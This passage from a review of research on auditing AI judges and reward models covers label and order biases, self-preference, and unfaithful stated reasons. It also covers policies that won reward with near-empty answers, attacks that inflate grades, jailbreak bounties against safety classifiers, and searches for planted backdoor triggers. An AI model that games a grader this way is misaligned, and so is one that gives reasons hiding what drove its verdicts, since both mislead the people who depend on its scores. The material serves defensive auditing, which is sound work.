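| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention it | Minimum for honest reasons |
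|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Educated over uneducated | Stories | 74% | 13% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New over old | Stories | 71% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human over AI | Stories | 45% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New over old | Answers | 37% | 46% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | New over old | Answers | 32% | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black over White | Answers | −3% | 46% | 1.5% |
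| Gemma 3 27B | Black over White | Answers | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the first three rows, labels swayed many verdicts, but the judges' stated reasons mostly didn't mention them. Gemma and Qwen mentioned date labels fairly often when judging answers but almost never when judging stories, although the labels shifted story verdicts nearly as much. So an auditor who finds that a judge mentions the label on one task can't assume it will do so on another.

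The ethnicity rows show the reverse, with frequent mentions but almost no net shift. A mention may even be a rejection. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that popularity is not a measure of accuracy, and chose the better answer. But over 1,756 prompts with similar claims, the same judge changed about 6 more verdicts in 100 than it would by chance, and it moved towards the alleged majority overall. An auditor therefore also shouldn't assume from a written rejection that the claim had no effect.

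All six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer judges is mixed. Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to an old, weak model changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but the prompt told the judges to ignore names, and the older GPT-4o also changed only 6. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 for the newer judges, about as many as for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues didn't measure how often the judges' stated reasons mentioned these cues.

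### When a label is evidence

A judge can reasonably favour an expert's answer. People who can't check a medical claim have good reason to trust a doctor over a stranger, and to be wary of an answer about antibiotics that dates from 1950. The labels in these experiments were false, but the judges could not detect this.

How far a label should move a verdict depends on how close the call is. Suppose experts' answers beat other people's 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. From the text alone, a judge gives the expert's answer a 45% chance of being better. If the label and the text are independent evidence, the combined odds are

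1.5 × 45/55 = 1.23

This is a 55% chance, so the label rightly changes the verdict. If the text had given the expert's answer only a 10% chance, the label would raise it to 14%, and the verdict should stay the same. Auditors can test for this pattern, because a label that works as reasonable evidence should change the verdict in close cases but not in clear ones.

Some of the results fit this defence. GPT-4o's preference for new texts was stronger for factual answers than for stories, as expected if dates matter because facts go out of date. But an author's education is little evidence of a story's quality when the judge can read the story itself, and the 74% shift occurred with stories. The defence also justifies only the verdicts. A judge that relies on a label for good reasons could still say so, at least when the prompt allows an explanation.

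Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to answers, and all five of the 2026 judges favored those answers less. Their distrust may have been sensible, because some references were absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest. The researchers conclude that only a test with real citations could show whether this distrust was a bias. Similarly, an auditor could attach true labels about authors and check whether judges that follow them become more accurate. But if a developer wants verdicts based on the text alone, any shift is an error, and the simplest remedy is to remove the labels before judging.

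### Testing for stability instead of honesty

A faithful reason is one that describes what actually determined the verdict. This is hard to check directly, because nobody can list everything in two texts that might have influenced a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, replace the question with one that an experiment can answer. They call a judge cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue C, while the texts X stay fixed, changes neither the verdict r nor the reason e:

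P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

E is an average, and φ is any measurable property of the reason, such as how closely its wording matches a label. A judge can satisfy the first equation but not the second, for example by choosing the same summary under both labels but calling it "precise" under one and "concise" under the other.

The experiment compares five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
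|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct labels |
| Flip | The labels swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

In most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. Because the two summaries had the same content, any change of verdict between conditions had to come from the labels.

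The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they learned that the first set of labels was wrong, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries had not changed. Their reasons also changed when their verdicts did not, but the size of that change is hard to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between reasons, but by their own formula, unrelated texts would score about 0.5. Two reasons for the same verdict should score much lower.

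The researchers also tried making the judge collect its evidence first. It had to write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, before it could state a preference. It then scored the summaries using only those notes. This cut the share of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. Just telling the judge to consider the same four criteria had almost no effect on that share and made judges more vulnerable to padding. When they lengthened one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points with the criteria prompt, 4 to 11 with an ordinary prompt and at most 2 with the evidence-first method.

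Some of this improvement comes from ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries, but a judge that called everything a tie would pass any invariance test and be useless. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat invariance as necessary but not sufficient. They report no confidence intervals, and their results may not carry over to larger judges.

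### Order effects

Some influences don't come with a label. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and an auditor can detect this by presenting each pair in both orders. Since a judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, Lukassen and colleagues subtract those changes:

excess = share changed after swapping − share changed after repeating

The excess was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the five judges from 2026. The problem still appears in other tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries and gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order in which the summaries were shown. In 87% of these cases, it chose the summary shown second both times.

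*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how the order of two answers affected the verdicts of 21 AI judges, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders picks each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19. Yet Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same items again. Order mattered more on harder questions. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers.

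### Favouring answers from the same family

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, meaning models from the same developer and line. This is difficult to measure because the family may simply write better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate the two with the most careful design so far. Four families of open models supplied both answers and judges. Each judge compared all six pairings of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which makes

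194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts

No model judged its own answers. The obvious measure is how much more a judge supports its own family than the others. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), but the figures mostly tracked the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers therefore held the answers fixed and compared the judges:

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
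|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

In all four families, the judge favored its own family's text, by 6.7 points on average. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs, although the two human annotators agreed only two thirds of the time. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this shrank the statistical effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect.

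Order effects probably hide some of the preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie whenever the judge reversed it after the answers changed places. The judges reversed 55% of their verdicts, and Gemma's judge reversed 79% of its own. Random indecision can't explain rates that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

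These were 2024 models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, which answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.97 is close to the most it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it isn't yet clear whose rankings are closer to clinical judgment.

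Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, by 0.09 places. The preference seems to come from the text itself, perhaps its style or structure, so the judge can give a respectable reason for it, such as a clear layout.

Studies differ on whether judges favour their own model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are modestly lenient towards theirs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in any of three families after removing differences in quality and difficulty. An auditor therefore has to test the particular judge for this preference on the particular task.

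### What written reasons are good for

An auditor can check the claims in a judge's stated reason without knowing what caused the verdict. For example, if a judge writes that an answer gets a date wrong and the date is right, the auditor has found an error. These checks are quicker when the judge includes quotations, as in the evidence-first method.

A judge's stated reasons can also help auditors decide what to test. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity, which would justify swapping the labels, even though the swap then showed almost no net preference. Auditors can also compare the reasons from both runs. If a judge calls an answer "thorough" when an expert supposedly wrote it and "wordy" when the source is unknown, the label is affecting its reasons, even if the verdict stays the same.

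When a judge doesn't mention a factor, an auditor can infer very little about whether it affected the verdict. In its verdicts on the ELI5 answers, GPT-4o never mentioned the author's gender, which shifted its choices by 2 points, or the date, which shifted them by 30.

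## Searching for inputs that get the wrong score

Labelled and paired tests score a sample of inputs, so they can estimate how often a scorer goes wrong. In a search, the auditor picks a kind of error, such as a high score for a worthless answer, and searches for inputs that produce it. If a reward model badly overrates 10 of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, an auditor who tests 1,000 random tokens has a 7.5% chance of finding at least one of them, while testing every token would find all ten.

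One wrongly scored input proves that a flaw exists but doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use. A rare flaw can still do great harm once attackers or a training algorithm find it. A search that finds nothing rules out a flaw only if it covered every possible input, which is feasible only when the set of inputs is small.

### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues kept the set of possible answers small by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The reward models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored 256,000.

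Similar reward models gave very different rankings. One developer built reward models on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "love", and also gave a high score to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The Llama version put "freedom" first. The Gemma version gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama version gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

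To compare reward models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to the website EloEverything had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models ranked roughly 22% of pairs in opposite orders, and a reward model and the visitors did so for roughly 35%. The corresponding rank correlations (Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders) were 0.55 and 0.29. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of their disagreement with the reward models is to be expected, but these differences don't explain why the reward models disagreed with each other.

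Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Part of the reason could be that positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a control for how positive or negative each word is. These are the numbers of reward models, out of ten, that significantly favoured common words:

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
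| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The bias is well supported for "worst" but mostly disappears for "best". Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words before preference training.

The framing of the question also affected the scores. When the question was about the greatest thing, most reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the ten models. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions and many tokens scored badly on both, so a good answer to one was not simply a bad answer to the other. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues worry that this makes reward models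 less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where safety training needs them to be sensitive.

Some of the lowest-scoring tokens were words for Black people and gay people. Two further results suggest that this wasn't just because the words were strange answers to the question. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of about 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. In a separate search of two- and three-token answers, a word for Jewish people appeared in the lowest-scoring answers for both "greatest" and "worst". This looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all than hostility toward it, which should have made the word score well as an answer to "worst". The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in safety training data, much as neutral terms for minorities appeared mostly in hateful sentences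 in one of the datasets from the moderation audit.

### From one word to real answers

One objection is that chatbots rarely answer in one word. Reward models see few such answers in training, so their scores for single tokens might be noise that never affects a real policy.

Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers, using gradients to swap tokens step by step to raise or lower the score. Code fragments still scored badly, and answers that stressed the question's subjectivity still scored well. But other results support the objection. For one Gemma-based reward model, the best bare word scored about 4.6, while the best three-token answer, a single word with formatting marks and a full stop, scored 9.4. Presentation may therefore matter more than the choice among the top words. Many of the best longer answers were also ungrammatical strings that a chatbot would be unlikely to write.

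*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the scores are noise, using word lists that psychologists had already validated and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were of medium size, and the preferences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

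They traced the difference back to the language models underneath. If a token has probability p under one language model and q under another, its score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor is large when the two models disagree about a token, and the first is close to zero when neither model is likely to produce it. A token whose probability rises from 1% in one model to 50% in the other scores 1.0, while one that rises from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing, despite its bigger ratio. To check the measure, the researchers trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words better than the alternatives did. They then compared Gemma and Llama models of many sizes, and "Freedom" leaned further towards Llama than "Love" did in all 21 pairings. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families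 on identical preference data.

One-word scores therefore reveal a stable preference that a reward model inherits from its base model. But that preference could disappear in a page of text. Testing this would require training policies with both kinds of reward model and comparing their full answers.

### Graders that pass near-empty answers

Training a policy against an AI judge can also uncover inputs that get the wrong score, even when nobody is looking for them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with the policy's answer and a reference answer, and replied yes or no. During one run, the policy's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that announce a solution, and the judge kept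 marking these phrases as correct.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. A false positive here is a worthless answer that the judge accepts:

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst combination of answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
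| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |

GPT-4o accepted even answers with no words up to 36% of the time. An ordinary labelled test would not have revealed the problem. On normal answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.90 and Qwen2.5-72B's was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o did.

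A policy would settle on such answers because they can earn more reward. If it can solve 30% of the problems and the judge accepts an empty phrase 67% of the time, answering with the phrase instead of trying to solve the problems more than doubles its reward.

Some simple remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the two answers, cut the larger model's rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. A judge often needs to see such questions to grade the answers.

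Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, each labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and its agreement with human graders was still 0.90. The extra examples account for only part of the improvement, since the same base model trained on the 160,000 answers alone accepted near-empty answers 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst.

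None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data, so the repair generalised. But a fixed list of ten can't show whether a new search would find others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes later work that searched a judge's own output probabilities for tokens that fool it. These tokens pushed false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The survey treats that as an upper limit, because more realistic additions produced rates of 28% to 58% on judges built on Llama and at most 23% on those built on Qwen or Gemma. Combining several judges may help less than their number suggests. In another study in the survey, nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

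No one seems to have published a retest of the ten answers on the leading judges of 2026. A developer can run one with only a few hundred questions and no human labels, because a judge should fail every near-empty answer.

### Fifteen attacks and eight defences

People who want a better grade can also search deliberately for changes that raise it. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks in which the attacker controls only the answer under review. They started from deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, including translation, summarising and maths. Eight attacks make fixed changes, and seven search step by step for a better change. The most effective was a fixed combination of simple tricks. On translation, it succeeded 95% of the time when four judges scored answers individually. When the judges compared the poor answer with a good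 one, they failed to pick the good one 51% of the time.

The 95% sounds worse than it is, because of how the researchers define success. They subtract any change in the answer's measured quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the change in its score out of ten:

gain = (new score − old score) / 10 − (new quality − old quality)

Any gain above zero counts as a success, even if the judge's score doesn't change. For example, if the added text lowers a translation's quality from 0.40 to 0.35 and the judge still gives it 3 out of 10, the gain is 0.05. The average gain is therefore more informative than the success rate. GPT-5 had a success rate of 83% but an average gain of only 0.12, or about one point out of ten. For gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the figures were 92% and 0.26.

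The judge's prompt made a large difference. Under one attack, a judge built on Mistral-7B failed to pick the good answer 38% of the time with one widely used prompt and 96% of the time with another. Li and colleagues built a more robust prompt by changing one part at a time. It lowered the failure rate to 14%, even though they had tuned it on a different judge. Judges were also easier to fool about summaries than about reasoning or maths, where correctness is less a matter of opinion.

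The researchers also tested eight defences on translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded without any. The table shows five of them:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Rejecting answers with improbable passages | 22% | 40% |
| Screening answers with another language model | 27% | 67% |
| Marking the answer off from the instructions | 61% | 93% |
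| Repeating the instructions after the answer | 64% | 92% |

For the two defences that reject answers, "normal function" is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it is how well they preserve the judge's usual scores. No defence was best on every measure, and the ones that needed little compute and preserved normal scores did nothing to stop the attacks.

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, since none of the attackers knew which defence they faced. A small test on a commercial judging service from Alibaba shows how a more persistent attacker might succeed. The standard attacks barely changed the service's scores, and a search tailored to it did not reliably raise them either. Combining that search with irrelevant padding raised the scores of a flawed answer substantially, but only at some lengths, and the researchers tried this on only one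 answer.

### Hours of failed attacks as evidence

Developers often pay people to attack their safety classifiers, which is called red-teaming, and report how long the classifiers withstood the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers trained on artificial examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received eight forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was $35,000.

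An answer counted if it met at least half as many items on a checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards. AI judges did this grading. The researchers call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. They tested four versions of the system:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
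| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.07% |
| Reads answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.04% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.04% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Interpreting this result requires the refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would also prevent every jailbreak. The refusal rate was 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests. It includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

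The final version has the best record, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the third version's rate that chance is 48%, so there is little evidence that the final version is better than the third. Attempts by one person also tend to resemble each other, which makes the evidence weaker than the totals suggest. The researchers also changed the rules in the later rounds, replacing half of the questions and giving participants sample questions with their checklists.

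The number of hours spent searching is equally hard to interpret. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,736 hours without one would give 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. Ten people working full time could reach 580 hours in less than two weeks. The estimate also applies only to attackers with skills, tools and incentives similar to the testers'.

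In the third version, participants in the bounty programme found no strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute later showed that automated testing could defeat classifiers that had withstood long human testing.

Long red-teaming is still good evidence that casual attackers will struggle. Attackers who get past a classifier may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that disguise requests. The model normally got 74% right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that someone may find an attack that reduces accuracy even less. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks,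 so an auditor has to test the complete system as well as the classifier.

### Looking for a planted trigger

Searching for a backdoor is harder, because the auditor wants to find one particular input, the trigger, and many others may produce the same bad behaviour. Some backdoors provably cannot be found by searching, but those that come from ordinary training on poisoned examples may be findable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained such backdoors into about 800 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one group, the models are safety classifiers that label harmful prompts "safe" when the trigger is present. In others, the trigger makes a chatbot answer harmful requests or changes the tone of its answers.

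The auditor in these experiments had the model's weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method was to insert each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

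The researchers put the trigger in the pool of candidates themselves, so that result shows that an auditor could often recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would have tried it. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a Llama 3 model's vocabulary would include any given token only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary solves this for one-token triggers and takes about five times as many tests, but there are far too many phrases to test them all.

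Methods that use gradients can search among phrases, but the three that Hughes and colleagues tried found general-purpose jailbreaks and never a planted trigger. The basic method looks for any text that makes the model comply, so a jailbreak meets its goal as well as the trigger does.

The ranking method has a similar problem when a model is easy to fool. For one safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking did not help identify it. In a chatbot built on the same model, the trigger was 345 places down the list. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads with a second measurement that uses the model's weights. It estimates how much a token weakens the link between the input and the parameters behind the normal behaviour. Planted triggers usually weakened this link more than jailbreaks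 did.

Phrases that weren't used to train a backdoor can also trigger it, so an auditor could find such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. In one of the models trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the bad behaviour, up to 97% of the time. To find a backdoor with no fixed wording, such as one that makes a model hostile whenever a certain person comes up, an auditor needs to search over topics instead of tokens.

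A failing input that an auditor finds is a good reason not to deploy the model, even if it isn't the planted trigger. But the developer may train the model to resist that input and assume the problem is fixed, while the trigger still works.

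## Translating a reward model into a written rubric

Paired tests and searches for bad inputs find a reward model's faults one at a time. An auditor may also want a one-page overview of what the reward model scores highly. One way to get it is to look for a rubric that leads an AI judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

The idea was first tried on human choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed a language model pairs of answers, along with the choice people had made, and asked for principles that would explain each choice. They merged similar principles, tested how often each one pointed to the answer people had chosen, and kept the best few as a "constitution". They then checked whether a judge following the constitution could reproduce people's choices on new pairs.

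### How ARGO searches for a rubric

In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same strategy to reward models. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), starts with pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model, the generator, writes candidate rubrics.
2. A judge compares the answers in each pair using one of the rubrics. The rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
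3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator so that it writes more rubrics like the ones that scored well.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the generator's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The judge stays the same throughout, so any improvement has to come from the text of the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average of

KL(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

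where p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the judge's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poor a forecast q is if the true probability is p. It is zero only when the two are equal. If the reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance, the divergence depends on the judge's probability like this:

| Judge's probability | Divergence | Prefers the same answer? |
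|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.11 | Tie |
| 27% | 0.46 | No |
| 99% | 0.67 | Yes |

ARGO scores a judge lower for picking the right answer with far too much confidence than for leaning towards the wrong one. It therefore favours rubrics that reproduce the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Sodhi and colleagues evaluate the finished rubrics with a simpler measure, the share of new pairs on which the judge and the reward model prefer the same answer.

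For one reward model, the rubrics became simpler over 1,000 training steps. Early ones contained overrides, such as a cap on the overall grade of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones used percentage weights, and the last ones left most of the weighing to the judge. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the change to the overrides being easy to misapply. A rule can therefore disappear from a rubric because the judge applied it badly, even if the reward model still penalises the fault it targeted.

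### Two groups of raters

Sodhi and colleagues extracted rubrics from two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The top rubrics differed in several ways:

| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Address the request directly | Deliver exactly what was asked, with few extras |
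| Accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria, after concrete output, which counts "even if minor inaccuracies" | Second of six criteria |
| Missing information | Guess if the user invites speculation | Ask one targeted question |
| User's premise | Accept it | No rule, but avoid excessive validation |
| Caution | Mark down refusals to guess | Prefer refusals of under 60 words |

Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first reward model could encourage flattery like that seen in GPT-4o. They also point out that the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the differences between the rubrics aren't due only to the raters' tastes. The experts' rubric contains contradictory instructions, one to require the user's language and another to tolerate the wrong language if the answer reads naturally.

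A third reward model, trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked, compared pages with the same content but different designs. The rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons. That preference is reasonable if only appearance matters, but a developer using this reward model to train a model to design web pages would need a second signal for functionality, as Sodhi and colleagues recommend. The heavy weight on content is odd, because content should have made little difference between pages that shared it. A rubric may therefore give a criterion a lot of weight even if it explains few of the preferences.

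### What 76% agreement leaves unexplained

Rubrics fitted to the ordinary users' reward model were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with only about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which gives the rubric a cleaner pattern to capture. However, they don't make clear which labels they used to score the rubrics fitted to users' choices. If they used the users' choices, the gap may show only that people are harder to predict than a reward model. If they used the reward model's labels, it may show only that a rubric does best at the task it was fitted to.

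Agreement of 76% is about halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement. The judge would probably have reached some of that without a rubric, because an AI judge already shares many common preferences, but Sodhi and colleagues give no figure for their judge without one. Findeis and colleagues compared agreement with and without a constitution on a dataset of human choices and found that the constitution barely changed it. To test whether their constitutions conveyed any information, they reversed all the labels, so that the judge had to prefer the answers people had rejected. Agreement with the reversed labels was 27% without a constitution and 66% with one, so the text can change a judge's verdicts considerably.

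The rubric and the reward model disagree on the remaining 24% of pairs. These disagreements hardly matter when the reward model gives both answers nearly the same score. They are more useful to an auditor when the scores are very different, because they may point to something the rubric leaves out.

Rare biases are easy to miss. If a quirk such as triple spacing decides 1% of the pairs, a rubric that omits it loses at most one percentage point of agreement. The margin of error on a test of 1,000 pairs is larger, at about 2.6 points either way, so a search for the rubric with the highest agreement could easily leave the quirk out. Findeis and colleagues' method by default discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. Yet a quirk that is rare in the test pairs can become common in a model's outputs after training against the reward model or best-of-N sampling.

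Two rubrics can also fit equally well but describe the reward model differently. If each agrees with it on 76% of pairs and they never fail on the same pair, they disagree with each other on 48%. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices, and that a good fit doesn't prove that people used those principles. A company could exploit this by publishing the most flattering account. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) produced simple rules that matched 91% of one biased classifier's decisions and 75% of another's, but showed less than half of each classifier's unfairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) repeated the result with more kinds of model and more measures of fairness.

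The quality of the fit also depends on the judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested judges on rubrics that reversed the numbering of the grades but kept their meanings, and found that no judge was fully immune. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it assesses at the same time.

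The choice of judge seems to matter more with some forms of rubric than with others. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had three Claude models grade the same security reports. All three passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when using a checklist of specific yes-or-no questions, but they passed 12.5%, 56% and 79% when using a general scale from 1 to 5 on which only a 5 counted as a pass. ARGO's rubrics combine broad criteria with a scoring scheme, so they may be closer to the scale than to the checklist, and another judge might not reproduce the 76%.

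### Explanations that predict the effect of an edit

An explanation can predict a reward model's choices without describing what causes them. After training, RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, produced explanations that let an AI judge pick the answer the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time. But more than half of the explanations failed a causal test, which added the named feature to one answer and removed it from the other. If the preferred answer has bullet points and the explanation mentions them, a judge can pick that answer even if the bullets had no effect on its score.

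By grouping RewardExplainer's explanations for 100 pairs, He and colleagues also produced something closer to a rubric, a list of 15 general preferences of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Some are sensible, such as preferring direct answers and procedures broken into steps. Others are more doubtful, such as preferring friendly rapport and a stated percentage of confidence.

He and colleagues looked for faults worth repairing by keeping only explanations that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six faults, including padding, polished vocabulary and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They had GPT-4o add such faults to answers people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer people had chosen. They mixed these examples with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. As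 a control, they trained another copy on the same total amount of ordinary data alone.

Each cell shows accuracy in percent for the original reward model, the control and the repaired version. The first two benchmarks test resistance to reward hacking and bias, and the third tests general ability:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
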